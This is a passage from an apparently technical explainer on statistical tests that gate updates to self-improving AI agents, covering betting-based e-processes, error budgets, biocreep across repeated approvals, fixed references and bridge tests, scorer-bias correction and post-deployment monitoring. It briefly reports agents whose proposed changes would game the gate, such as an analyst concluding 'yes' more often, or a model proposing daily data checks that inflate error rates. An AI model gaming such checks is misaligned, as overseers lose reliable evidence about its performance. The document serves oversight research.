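An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence that a developer may check at any time without raising the error rate. The simplest kind is a betting game. The incumbent and the candidate attempt the same tasks, and the gate ignores tasks on which they get the same result. The gate starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and stakes a fraction λ of its current wealth on the candidate winning the next disagreement. Its wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ if only the candidate succeeds and by 1 − λ if only the incumbent does.

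A candidate that is no better than the incumbent wins at most half of the disagreements, so the average multiplier is at most

½(1 + λ) + ½(1 − λ) = 1

The average wealth therefore never rises above 1. Suppose the gate stops and approves the candidate as soon as its wealth reaches 20, and that this happens with probability p. The average wealth at that point is at least 20p, and it can't exceed 1, so p is at most 1/20, or 5%. The same argument gives a threshold of 1/α for any error limit α, a result known as Ville's inequality. The limit covers the chance of ever reaching the threshold, so it holds no matter how often anyone looks. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) gives website experiments the same protection through p-values that remain valid whenever the user stops.

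If the gate stakes half its wealth each time, seven straight wins bring it to 1.5⁷ = 17.1 and eight bring it to 1.5⁸ = 25.6, so its wealth passes the 5% threshold at the eighth win. With one loss along the way, it needs ten wins.

Betting half the wealth on each disagreement works well only when the candidate is a large improvement. At that stake, the wealth tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than 63% of the disagreements. For a candidate that wins 60%, the best stake is one fifth of the wealth, and the wealth typically takes about 150 disagreements to reach 20. Wu and colleagues hedge by playing several games at once with different stakes and averaging the wealth across them.

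This game tests for superiority. To test for non-inferiority with a margin M, let X be the candidate's score minus the incumbent's on one task, which is 1, 0 or −1 for pass-or-fail tasks. After each task, including ties, the gate multiplies its wealth by

1 + λ(X + M)

If the candidate is worse by M or more, X averages −M or less. Then X + M averages zero or less, and the average multiplier is again at most 1. The stake can't be negative, since the gate would then be betting on the incumbent. It also can't be so large that one loss makes the wealth negative. A loss gives X = −1, so 1 − λ(1 − M) must be at least zero, and the permitted range is

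0 ≤ λ ≤ 1/(1 − M)

With a five-point margin, the largest stake is about 1.05. The formula is a rescaled case of the general one in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), which tests whether an average equals m by multiplying wealth by 1 + λ(X − m).

Ties now count as evidence: with a stake of 0.5 and a five-point margin, each tie multiplies the wealth by 1.025. An exact copy of the incumbent, which could never pass the superiority game, passes this one at the 5% level after 122 ties. For the 2.5% limit, the wealth must reach 40. A candidate that is equally good but disagrees with the incumbent on 8% of tasks gets there after about 270 tasks on average. That is fewer than the fixed 336 tasks the earlier paired test used for a 90% chance of approval, but an unlucky candidate can need many more than 270.

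### PACE limits the error of each decision

Self-improving agents usually keep a change to their own setup if their score rose. In June 2026 ZayxShawn compared this rule with PACE, a superiority game that stakes half the wealth and approves a change when the wealth reaches 20. The agents were small Qwen2.5 models, mostly solving school mathematics problems, and another model proposed edits to their prompts. Both rules used the same 40 tasks in every round. A separate set of 120 tasks showed whether each approved edit had helped.

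In one experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so that removing it was a known improvement. Under the rule "keep it if the score rose", agents adopted about three edits per run, and 30% to 42% of these brought no gain or did harm. PACE approved only the one real improvement. In another experiment, there was no large improvement to find, and the agents' answers varied at random. The same rule approved 13 to 21 edits per run, 72% to 100% of them false, and the smallest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. PACE approved fewer than one edit per run.

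PACE was this cautious partly because the test was so small. If it uses each of the 40 tasks once, a candidate needs a lead of at least 20 points to pass, which means eight wins without a loss. ZayxShawn also planted a milder instruction, whose removal raised the score by about 18 points. PACE gained 14 of those points on average. The usual rule gained all 18, although 17% of the edits it approved did harm.

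PACE's 5% limit on false approvals applies to each decision, not the whole run. Over 200 unacceptable candidates, it would allow ten false approvals on average. The proof also assumes that the candidate is fixed before the test, which isn't true when earlier results on the same 40 tasks have shaped the candidate. ZayxShawn acknowledges both limitations and argues that controlling each decision is enough in practice, because tests corrected across rounds sometimes missed the planted improvement entirely.

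### Statistical Gödel Machines limit the error of the whole series

A Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test and give each attempted change a share of an error budget. The share limits the probability that the test approves the change if it is no improvement. If the shares add up to at most δ, the chance of ever approving a change that is no improvement is at most δ, over any number of attempts. The attempts can influence one another, but each test must be valid given everything that happened before it.

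The experiment tested this on a program that computes integrals, where each change made the calculation finer or coarser. The table shows the results of 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds each. The screening-only rule adopted a change if it did better on eight tasks, and the other two rules added a betting test.

| Rule | Runs with a bad approval | Final success rate | Paired evaluations per run |
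|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| 5% limit for each test | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| 5% budget for the whole series | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

The betting test prevented the bad approvals but used eight to nine times the resources of screening. The whole-series budget made no further difference here, because the 5% limit on each test had already eliminated bad approvals. When Wu and colleagues required more accurate integrals, even screening alone made no mistakes.

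A second simulation mixed changes that helped, had no effect or did harm. With a separate limit for each test, 3.4% to 4.0% of runs had a bad approval, compared with 0.15% to 0.2% under the whole-series budget. The rate for separate limits was far below the 87% that their guarantee would allow after 40 independent tests. Nearly all the extra bad approvals were of changes with no effect. The whole-series budget also blocked real improvements. When each available gain was small, it approved 0.32 improvements per run, compared with 1.30 for separate limits.

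Whole-series control is therefore most useful when a single bad approval could do lasting damage, for example if the new agent can delete customer data. For prompt edits that a developer can easily undo, limiting the chance of error in each decision may be better. Neither kind of control prevents performance from declining over a series of correct approvals, because each new version can be slightly worse than the one it replaces and still be within the margin.

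### Reusing one test set safely

Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, uses a single test set for the whole series but hides the scores. The program that proposes candidates is told only which of them, if any, passed, so information about the test set can reach later candidates only through these decisions. REUSE divides the error budget over every possible sequence of decisions.

This leaves very little of the error budget for each comparison. With eight candidates per round, there are about 9.4 million possible histories in which three candidates have passed by round 50. Allowing for these histories, the round, the number of approvals and the current eight candidates reduces the error level for one comparison to about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. To pass, a candidate would have to win at least 47 tasks without losing any.

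Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that learns to classify types of forest. They did 30 runs with each rule, and in each run a language model proposed changes for 200 rounds. The table gives the total false approvals and the average final gain in percentage points.

| Rule | False approvals, 2,000 test examples | Gain | False approvals, 10,000 test examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
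| Keep the best score | 75 | 7.04 | 71 | 7.19 |
| 5% limit for each test | 4 | 6.45 | 3 | 7.23 |
| 5% budget, split evenly | 0 | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 |

REUSE probably beat the even split because it gives early rounds more of the error budget. Its first comparisons have an error level of 0.16%, against 0.003% for the even split. It needed only about three approvals per run to gain seven points. Keeping the best-scoring candidate led to an equally good final program despite 75 false approvals, so these mistakes did little lasting harm in this experiment.

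### Continual validation of AI analysts

Some developers can simulate as much fresh data as they need. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) does this for agents that analyse data and reach a yes-or-no conclusion. One agent decides whether a drug product delivers its active substance in the same way as a reference product, and the other decides whether an online shop should launch a new feature. The standard for approval is a limit on wrong "yes" conclusions, so it doesn't depend on how the incumbent performs.

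The method, continual validation, freezes each proposed version and runs it on newly simulated data for which the right answer is "no". It approves the version only if an upper confidence bound on the error rate is at most 4.52% in every simulated scenario. The chance of ever approving a version above that limit is at most 0.5%, which the method divides over the updates in shrinking shares. Even if a version above the limit were always wrong, the total error rate of any later decision would be at most

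4.52% + 0.5% × (1 − 4.52%) = 5%

Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten updates in each of 20 runs, intended to make the analysts more powerful (more likely to reach a correct "yes"). The last column compares the final power with that of an ideal gate given each version's error rate.

| Analyst | Highest error rate without validation | Highest error rate with it | Power retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug comparison | 0.098 | 0.045 | 82% |
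| Product launches | 0.183 | 0.044 | 96% |

A gate that checked only for higher power did worse than no gate on product launches, with error rates up to 0.817, because an analyst can raise its power by concluding "yes" more often. Using a fixed set of simulated studies allowed the drug analyst's error rate to exceed 5% in a fifth of the runs. In one run, Claude proposed checking the shop's data every day, which would have raised the error rate to 0.17. The gate rejected this, and Claude then designed a rule that allowed an early launch only on very strong evidence.

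The guarantee covers only situations that resemble the simulated ones. In at least 666 of 690 other scenarios, the approved drug analysts' rates stayed at or below 5%, and the highest rate was 5.8%. The simulations also took unusually little compute, because fixed code made each decision without calling a language model. A developer who has to run a whole agent on every simulated task could complete far fewer simulations.

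### Why later improvements are harder to approve

Each new candidate needs more evidence than the last because its share is smaller. If candidate k gets a share of 5%/[k(k + 1)] and each bet stakes half the wealth, the first candidate needs ten straight wins, the tenth needs 19 and the fiftieth needs 27. The improvements also usually get smaller, because a better incumbent leaves less to fix.

Wu and colleagues calculated the chance of approving a candidate that wins 55% of its comparisons, with at most 512 comparisons per test. The chance was 28.7% at a 5% level, but only 4.6% at the level for the tenth test. A better test could raise the second figure, but to no more than 14.6%. They also proved that if each test can use only a fixed number of such comparisons, the gate will almost certainly approve only finitely many changes, however long the series runs. Feng and co-authors had already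 described this loss of power for updates to medical software.

*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) shows that if the error budget restarts at its full level for every new attempt, the chance of a false approval approaches 100%. It also describes alpha-investing, in which each approval restores some of the budget. This leaves more budget for later tests, but it mainly limits the proportion of approvals that are false, so the number of false approvals can grow with the total number of approvals.

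A more efficient test can recover some of the lost power. Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, studied a simulated robot that learned new tasks and had to stay within five points of its past performance on old ones. With a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, the first update needed 4,229 pairs of trials per comparison, even if the robot's behaviour on the old tasks hadn't changed. A bound based on how often the two versions disagreed needed only 117. With 2,000 trials per update, the Hoeffding gate never approved anything. The disagreement-based gate made no false approvals but still missed 60.4% of the rounds in which a good update was available. The robot ended with a success rate of 59.6%, while one that practised old tasks and adopted every update reached 100%. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends that developers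 report a gate's power alongside its error rate.

Testing candidates in batches also saves money. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, compare eight candidates with one incumbent and pay for each of the incumbent's results only once. Their method reads scores in random order and stops when it finds an acceptable candidate or concludes that there is none. In their main experiment, a language model rewrote its own prompt. A candidate had to gain at least two points on mathematics and be non-inferior on general knowledge, with a two-point margin. The method divided a 5% error budget across the rounds and reached the correct decision every time, after reading an average of 19.4% of the scores.

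Wang and colleagues also ran new loops with this gate and with a smaller one that tested each candidate on three mathematics tasks and a few control tasks. Over three runs, the smaller gate approved 22 candidates, 18 of which did not meet the standard, and mathematics accuracy fell by 0.8 points. Their own gate approved three, all of which met the standard, and accuracy rose by 11.2 points. Its guarantee covers only the fixed tasks that the loop reuses. But on 500 new mathematics tasks, accuracy was on average 4.9 points higher with the final prompts from the main experiment than with the original prompts.

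The approval rule can also limit improvement. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rewrite their harness (the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model). The paper's rule compares a candidate's gain on tasks the incumbent fails with the largest change allowed on tasks the incumbent completes. If the errors allowed at each step add up to a fixed budget, the guaranteed gains also add up.

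Suppose the incumbent completes 95% of its tasks and the allowed change is five points. A candidate that fixed every failure would gain five points. The rule treats the whole allowed change as a loss, which is 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 points, so only 0.25 points remain to cover all measurement error. Almost no realistic test is that precise. Cai and colleagues' alternative rule subtracts each candidate's measured losses instead, so it can still approve a candidate that does no harm.

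A gate can also refuse good candidates. In one study, language models proposed 288 changes to an agent that writes data-analysis code, and the original gate, which used 48 tasks, approved only two. In a later, more thorough evaluation, between 26% and 39% of each group of changes appeared to meet the target. Further runs showed with 95% confidence that one of the refused changes raised the success rate by at least 5.6 points on the evaluation tasks.

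## How repeated approvals can wear performance down

Performance can fall even if the gate never approves a candidate outside the margin, because small losses within the margin add up from one incumbent to the next. Drug researchers call this decline *biocreep*.

In the test with 800 tasks per agent and a five-point margin, a candidate that completes 88% of tasks passes 48% of the time against an incumbent that completes 90%. None of these passes is a false approval, because a two-point loss is within the margin. Once that candidate becomes the incumbent, the next one is compared with 88%, so it has a fair chance of passing at 86%. Ten such approvals would lower the completion rate from 90% to 70%. Results vary more at lower completion rates, which makes the test harder to pass, so ten approvals would take about 30 candidates. A developer who proposed one version a week would reach 70% in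 about seven months.

Testing each agent on more tasks speeds up the decline. With 5,000 tasks per agent, a candidate two points worse than the incumbent passes more than 99% of the time, because the sample is large enough to show that the loss is well inside the margin.

Whether performance falls depends on the mix of candidates. In the 800-task test, a candidate two points better than the incumbent passes more than 99% of the time. If half the candidates were two points better and half two points worse, performance would rise. It would start to fall only if the worse candidates outnumbered the better ones by about two to one. That could easily happen if a developer keeps making the agent cheaper or faster and gives up a little quality each time.

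### Repeated safe policy improvement

A safe policy improvement guarantee with positive slack has the same weakness. If each new policy may lose up to ζ against the one before it, then after k updates the guarantee is only

V(πₖ) ≥ V(π₀) − kζ

where π₀ is the original incumbent. A slack of two points allows a loss of 20 points over ten updates. In the boat problem, where the incumbent scored 8.8 points more than a random policy and the slack was 8, a second update with the same slack could take the score below that of the random policy without breaking any guarantee. The problem also affects Deep SPI, which updates the current policy again and again and has a slack for every update.

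The formula gives the largest loss allowed. The likely loss is smaller because these methods choose policies that the data suggest are better than the incumbent, whereas a non-inferiority candidate may have been built to be cheaper. With zero slack, performance can't decline unless a guarantee fails.

### Biocreep in drug trials

In 2003, D'Agostino and colleagues listed the fear of biocreep among the issues in choosing a margin. In *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, Fleming (2008) blamed biocreep on wide margins. Suppose an existing antibiotic cures 80% of patients, and a 300-patient trial of a new one uses a 15-point margin. The new antibiotic could pass even if its cure rate in the trial were 5.9 points lower. If its true cure rate were 10 points lower, raising failures from 20% to 30%, it would still pass 18% of the time. Two or three generations of such trials could bring ineffective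 drugs to market.

One of Fleming's examples is a series of antifungal drugs for patients with a fever and too few white blood cells. The first, a form of amphotericin B, won approval in the 1970s based on small trials that gave no reliable evidence of benefit. In a later trial, it and a newer form each succeeded in 49% of patients. The third drug, voriconazole, succeeded in 23.7% of patients, against 30.1% for the newer form of amphotericin B, with an interval for the difference from −12 to −0.1 points. In 2001 an FDA advisory committee judged this evidence inadequate. With a 15-point margin, voriconazole would have passed, and another company could have tested a fourth drug against it.

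Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated series of 11 trials to see how often ineffective drugs would be approved. In the first trial, a company tested an effective drug against placebo. Patients on placebo had the bad outcome, such as death, at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. In each of the ten non-inferiority trials that followed, a new drug had to preserve half the effect of an approved one, as judged by the synthesis method. A drug counted as ineffective if the placebo rate was at most 1.10 times the rate on the drug, and as harmful if the placebo rate was lower than the rate on the drug.

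They ran each setting 1,000 times, with nine assumptions about how good the new drugs were. The table shows the worst of the nine rates when each trial ended after 100 bad outcomes.

| Effect of a given drug from trial to trial | Series that approved an ineffective drug | Series that approved a harmful drug |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Varies at random | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Shrinks steadily | 16.3% | 4.9% |

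Biocreep was rare in most settings as long as effects stayed constant. Larger trials helped much less when effects shrank. With 500 bad outcomes per trial, the highest rate of ineffective approvals was 10.2% when effects shrank, compared with 1.0% when they stayed constant.

The supply of new drugs could matter even more. In one setting with shrinking effects, no series approved an ineffective drug when the new drugs always came from the same range, but 23.3% did when new drugs were on average slightly worse than the current standard. The second case is most like software updates, because developers usually build each version from the last. Ignoring the uncertainty about the existing drug's effect raised the figure to 44%. Series that approved an ineffective drug also tended to start with a larger overestimate of the first drug's effect, which made every later test easier. Choosing the comparator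 that gave an ineffective drug the best chance of passing made little difference, probably because nobody in the simulation knew the drugs' true effects.

These rates include only drugs that were nearly useless or worse, and smaller declines were more common. After 11 trials in one setting with constant effects, the standard drug still had a ratio of 1.5 in the median series, but the ratio had fallen to 1.29 or less in 5% of series. Designers of an oversight layer would want to prevent a loss of that size, even if the agent were still better than doing nothing.

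### How often it happens in practice

Real drug approvals have shown little sign of biocreep. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed 175 new drug applications from 2002 to 2009 in *New Drug Approval* (2010). Of these, 43 included non-inferiority trials, and FDA approved 18 on the strength of those trials, whose margins ranged from 5% to 20%. GAO found no evidence of biocreep, according to FDA Law Blog's *GAO issues report on non inferiority studies* (2010). Psychiatric News' *FDA Reviews Use of Controversial Clinical Trials Design* reports GAO's view that FDA had minimised the potential for it. But a long chain of replacements is unlikely with only 18 approvals in eight years, and software can go through that many versions in a few months.

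Results from non-inferiority trials are also mildly reassuring. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, collected results from 63 registered trials and found the new treatments slightly better on average than the existing ones. They concluded that a decline was "not imminent, at least on average".

Non-inferiority margins alone give limited protection against degradation. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, used the margins and sample sizes of 174 trials to simulate how well each trial would screen out worse treatments. If 69% of new treatments were worse than the standard, on average 52% of those that passed would still be worse. If half were worse, 36% of those that passed would be. The margins removed some bad treatments, but the share of worse treatments among those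 that passed depended mostly on what companies chose to test. There is no reason to assume that the candidates reaching a gate will be as good as the treatments in the registry.

Poor assay sensitivity also makes biocreep more likely. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, and every treatment that passes this way lowers the standard for the next trial. Biocreep is also more likely when researchers test each new product only against the previous generation. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises this concern about heart stents and valves. Many trials of these devices allowed a large loss of efficacy even though the new device had no clear advantage in return.

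### Updates to medical software

In 2019 the FDA proposed that makers of medical software based on machine learning agree on an update procedure in advance and then release updates without a new review each time. The proposal didn't specify the procedure. *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2021) compared several procedures that a regulator might choose.

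Diagnostic software usually has two scores. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients it flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag. Under the rule Feng and colleagues used, an update is acceptable if it is non-inferior on every score and superior on at least one.

Requiring a gain on one score doesn't prevent a decline. Suppose the software starts at 80% on both scores and the margin is five points. The first update lowers sensitivity to 77.5% and raises specificity to 81.25%. The second raises sensitivity to 78.75% and lowers specificity to 78.75%. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, yet the software is now worse than the original on both scores. If this pattern continues, both scores will be 75% after eight updates.

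They compared six policies:

- approve every update
- compare each update with the latest approved version
- compare each update with the first version
- BAC, which compares each update with every version approved so far and limits the number of bad approvals
- BABR, which makes the same comparisons and allows more errors after real improvements
- never update

For the last two policies with tests, BAC and BABR, an approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier, so biocreep counts as an error. BAC keeps the expected number of bad approvals in a moving window below a limit, which was 0.2 in any 15 rounds. It tests an update against the oldest version first, then the next oldest, and stops at the first failure. Because the order is fixed, every comparison can use the full error level for that update. Once a test leaves the window, BAC can reuse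 that test's share of the error allowance, which would otherwise eventually run out.

BABR also identifies benchmarks, which are versions shown to be better than the previous benchmark, and each new benchmark increases its error budget. It limits the ratio of bad approvals to benchmarks. Feng and colleagues divide by the number of benchmarks rather than approvals because a company could inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two equally good versions.

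### What the simulations showed

The first simulation used the alternating pattern above over 200 rounds. In the second, proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. In the third, a company retrained the same kind of model on a growing set of data. The table gives sensitivity, and specificity followed a similar pattern.

| Policy | Steady decline, at the end | Decline and improvement, average | Retraining, average |
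|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every update | no better than guessing | 76.2% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the latest | 71.5% | 79.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the first | 77.9% | 76.6% | 84.5% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |

Comparing only with the latest version allowed biocreep in the first simulation. Over about nine approvals, sensitivity fell by seven points and specificity by almost as much. Every policy that compared with older versions prevented most of this decline.

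In the second simulation, comparing with the first version did almost as badly as approving everything. The first version was at about 70%, so once the software had improved to 80%, a version at 75% still looked like an improvement. Comparing with the latest version did best, slightly ahead of BAC and BABR, because the proposals got worse quickly enough to fail against a recent version and the test was able to use a looser error level. This comparison does fail when candidates get worse in steps smaller than the margin.

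BAC and BABR missed or delayed some improvements. In the retraining simulation, they averaged 1.5 points lower than the policy of comparing with the latest version and nearly ten points lower than the policy of approving everything. However, all the policies that allowed updates ended up at about the same level. A company that misses a small improvement can often win approval later, once its improvements add up to one large enough to detect.

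A fourth simulation removed that chance to catch up. Every proposal was four points better on both scores than the latest approved version, so each delay in approval also lowered the next proposal's scores. BABR's final version was about four points behind the one chosen by comparing each proposal with the latest approved version. BABR did somewhat better than BAC because the frequent improvements gave it more error budget.

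### When the rankings change

These policies assume that a version that is better today will still be better next month. The fifth simulation tested them when that isn't true, using scores that rose and fell in a regular cycle. Every proposal was worse on average than the version in use.

When all versions rose and fell together, keeping their ranking the same, BAC and BABR made about as few bad approvals as in a stable environment. They did poorly when the cycles were out of step, because a bad proposal could look better for a few rounds. Average sensitivity was 68.7% with BAC and 71.2% with no updates.

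A stricter error limit would not solve this, since the proposal really is better at the time of the test. When rankings keep changing, it isn't clear which approvals are bad. Feng and colleagues recommend tracking the scores of all previous proposals to check that their order is stable. They also suggest that human experts review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with the automatic policy handling updates in between.

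The results come from 50 simulated runs per setting of software whose predictions don't affect the outcome. An agent that acts changes its own future tasks, which could make rankings less stable. The policies therefore apply to such an agent only by analogy, though the analogy is much closer than the one with drug trials.

### Evidence-Governed Evolution

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (November 2026) applies non-inferiority testing to agents that change their own prompts, memory or tools. Under its method, Evidence-Governed Evolution (EGE), a candidate version must beat the incumbent by a stated amount on at least one main objective. It must also be non-inferior to a *fixed reference* on every ability that the developer wants to protect. The fixed reference is an early approved version that stays the comparator after later updates.

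The fixed reference stops biocreep in the protected abilities. If the margin is five points, every approved version is less than about five points below the reference, no matter how many updates there have been, unless a test wrongly passes one. In the running example, a version that had slipped from 90% to 86% would pass a test against the original only 9% of the time, and one at 84% would pass about 0.5% of the time.

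A main objective can still decline if it isn't also on the protected list, because a gain on one main objective is enough for approval. An agent could trade a loss on one for a gain on another, as in the sensitivity and specificity example. A developer can prevent this by also putting the main objectives on the protected list, which the rule allows.

### Replacing the reference

A developer may eventually want a newer reference. EGE requires a *bridge test*, a non-inferiority test of the new reference against the old one, with fresh data, its own margin and its own share of the error budget. The losses allowed by the bridge tests then add up:

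total loss ≤ ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_K

where ε is the margin for candidates against the current reference, and ρ₁ to ρ_K are the margins of the K bridge tests. The proof splits the difference between the current version and the original into one step for each reference and adds up the largest loss allowed at each step.

Suppose ε is five points and the developer replaces the reference three times, each time using a bridge test with a two-point margin. The current version can be at most 5 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 11 points worse than the original. If the original completed 90% of tasks, the current version completes at least 79%, however many ordinary updates there were. Without bridge tests, each new reference might be five points worse than the last, and the total loss could reach 20 points. If every bridge test has a margin of zero, the maximum loss stays at five points.

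The sum is valid only if every bridge test uses the same score and the same distribution of tasks. The antifungal trials did not use the same score. They defined persistent fever differently, and the same drug succeeded in 49% of patients in one trial and 30.1% in the next, so the two results can't be added together.

### A scorer that favours each new version

If the scorer is biased, performance can decline without any comparison of scores showing it. Suppose each update makes the agent's answers longer and more confident, and the scorer gives the new version three points too many relative to the old one. A version that is three points worse then gets the same score. After ten such updates, the recorded completion rate is still 90%, but the true rate is 60%. Comparing each version with a fixed reference doesn't help if the bias also accumulates, because the scorer may then give the tenth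 version 30 points too many relative to the reference.

EGE corrects for this bias separately for every candidate. On a sample of calibration tasks, a more trusted scorer, such as a panel of people who don't know which agent did the work, also grades both agents. The developer estimates how much the everyday scorer exaggerates the candidate's lead and computes

corrected lower bound = lower bound on the scored lead − upper bound on the exaggeration

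If the lower bound on the scored lead is 12 points and the scorer may inflate that lead by up to 10, the lower bound on the true lead is 2 points. Each candidate needs its own estimate of this inflation because an update can change aspects of style that affect the score.

The correction requires a very large number of tasks. The paper's planning example assumes three tests per candidate and a candidate whose true result is ten points above what a test requires. One test of the first candidate takes 16,913 evaluation tasks and 67,651 calibration tasks. By the hundredth test event, the total is about 232,000 tasks.

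The calibration tasks already need grades from the trusted scorer, so the developer could use those grades directly. Under the same Hoeffding bound, about 4,200 tasks graded by the trusted scorer alone would be enough for the first candidate. The correction makes sense only with a bound that accounts for how much results vary. If the two scorers nearly always agree, the developer could use such a bound to estimate the exaggeration from far fewer tasks.

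### The simulation of the scorer correction

The simulation tested only this correction, using 3,000 series of ten candidates each. A candidate needed a gain of at least five points on the main objective, where good candidates were 25 points better than the incumbent and bad ones were 10 points worse. The protected ability never changed and no reference was replaced, so the results can't show whether EGE prevents biocreep.

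When the scorer added 25 points to every candidate's lead, a gate without the correction approved a bad candidate in 2,997 of the 3,000 series. This was almost inevitable, because the added points made bad candidates look 15 points better than the incumbent. The corrected gate approved no bad candidates. With 5,000 tasks in each sample, it also refused between a quarter and a half of the good candidates, depending on the scorer's bias, but it approved all of them with 20,000 tasks.

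In another run, the calibration tasks were unrepresentative, with an exaggeration of five points compared with 25 on the evaluation tasks. The corrected gate then approved a bad candidate in every series, even with 100,000 tasks per sample. Nobody has tested EGE on a real agent, and the paper says such a test is still needed.

### Comparing the defences

The defences differ most after the agent has improved. Suppose the first version completes 90% of tasks, a later one completes 96%, and candidates then start to get worse. Suppose also that the margin is five points and every test gives the correct result.

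| Defence | Lowest completion rate allowed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the latest version only | no limit | none |
| Compare with the first version | 85% | allows most of the improvement to disappear |
| Compare with all past versions | 91% | old versions must attempt new tasks |
| Require a gain over the latest version | 96% | refuses equally good but cheaper candidates |
| Allow five points of loss in total | 91% | needs very narrow margins |

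A total loss allowance is the least practical option if the gate applies it to every update. Splitting five points equally across ten approvals leaves a margin of half a point for each. If both agents complete 90% of tasks, each comparison then needs about 75,700 tasks per agent for 90% power, while a direct comparison with a five-point margin needs 757. If the developer can still run the first version, testing against it directly is a better way to measure the distance from it than a chain of precise comparisons. EGE's allowance needs fewer tasks because only a change of reference uses it up.

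Comparing each new version with all past versions protects earlier improvements, and in practice the comparison with the best past version is the strictest. A developer can therefore avoid most of the comparisons by keeping only the first version and the best one so far as comparators. A version should have to pass a superiority test before it counts as the best, as BABR's benchmarks do, because the highest observed score is often partly luck.

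Researchers can sometimes avoid the chain by testing all the candidates in one trial. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* does this with different lengths of a treatment to find the shortest effective one. Testing slightly shorter courses one at a time, each against the last one adopted, would invite biocreep. A developer with several smaller and cheaper versions of an agent could similarly test them all against the original at once.

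Requiring a candidate to improve performance makes sense when the change has no other benefit. If the candidate is cheaper, it is usually better to compare it with a fixed reference and allow a justified margin, because the developer can then accept one small loss in performance without accepting another at every update.

### When a fixed reference becomes obsolete

A reference stops being useful when the agent has become much better than it, because a new version could then perform much worse than the current agent and still be within the margin. The first version may also stop working if it relies on a tool that no longer exists or a hosted model that the provider has withdrawn. Even if it still runs, it may fail new kinds of tasks it wasn't built for, and any candidate would then look good by comparison.

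Changes in the tasks also affect the original reason for trusting the reference. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on drugs that prevent migraine, recommends basing margins partly on the original placebo-controlled trials, not only on the latest comparison between two drugs. That approach still relies on constancy, whose failure caused the most trouble in Everson-Stewart and Emerson's simulations. A developer should therefore rerun the reference and the null policy on current tasks.

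The developer should do the bridge test while the old reference still runs and can attempt the same tasks as its replacement. If the tasks have changed, a bridge test on the new tasks measures the loss only on those tasks, and the developer can't add that loss to losses measured on the old ones. If the old reference no longer runs, nobody can measure how far its replacement has fallen below it.

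## Monitoring after the handover and returning control to the incumbent

An approved candidate can fall behind the incumbent when the tasks change, even if nobody updates the candidate. Once the candidate handles every task, the log gains no new results from the incumbent, so nobody can repeat the comparison that justified the approval.

After the handover, the candidate's own record is not enough to tell whether the incumbent would now do better. Suppose the candidate completed 90% of server alerts when it took over and now completes 80%. The alerts may have become harder, in which case the incumbent might do no better. Or a software change may have broken one of the candidate's tools, and the incumbent would still complete 90%. If the alerts become easier, the candidate may stay at 90% even though the incumbent would now reach 98%.

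### Keeping some tasks with the incumbent

The oversight layer can keep the comparison going by sending a random share of tasks, r, to the incumbent. The total number of tasks needed to show that the candidate's loss exceeds the margin M is about

N = 10.51 × [p₁(1 − p₁)/r + p₂(1 − p₂)/(1 − r)] / (loss − M)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the completion rates of the incumbent and the candidate. As before, the 10.51 gives a 90% chance of detection and a 2.5% limit on false alarms.

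Suppose the company gets 1,000 alerts a day, the margin is five points, and the candidate saves $0.50 per alert. The candidate then drops to 80% while the incumbent stays at 90%.

| Share kept with the incumbent | Days until detection | Extra failures by then | Saving given up per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39 | 3,800 | $5 |
| 5% | 8.3 | 790 | $25 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 410 | $50 |
| 20% | 2.7 | 220 | $100 |
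| 50% | 2.1 | 105 | $250 |

Keeping 5% costs $20 a day more than keeping 1% and reveals the fault a month earlier. If the candidate is also better than the incumbent, say by two points, the 5% share causes one extra failure a day.

Comparing the candidate with its own past record is much faster. About 670 alerts, less than a day's work, would show that it had fallen more than five points below 90%. That wouldn't show whether the incumbent would do better, but it could trigger a temporary even split of alerts between the two, which would answer that question in about two more days. The incumbent's permanent 5% share is still useful when the alerts get easier and the candidate's record shows no drop. In the example where the incumbent would reach 98%, that share would show that the candidate was doing worse in about six days.

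The two agents must not interfere with each other. If the candidate leaves servers badly configured, the incumbent will fail on those servers too, and the measured gap will shrink. Assigning each server to only one agent reduces this problem, but alerts from the same server then no longer count as independent.

These figures assume one planned test. A team that checks the results every day needs an e-process or a similar correction, and will usually wait longer for an alarm.

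### Who has to prove what

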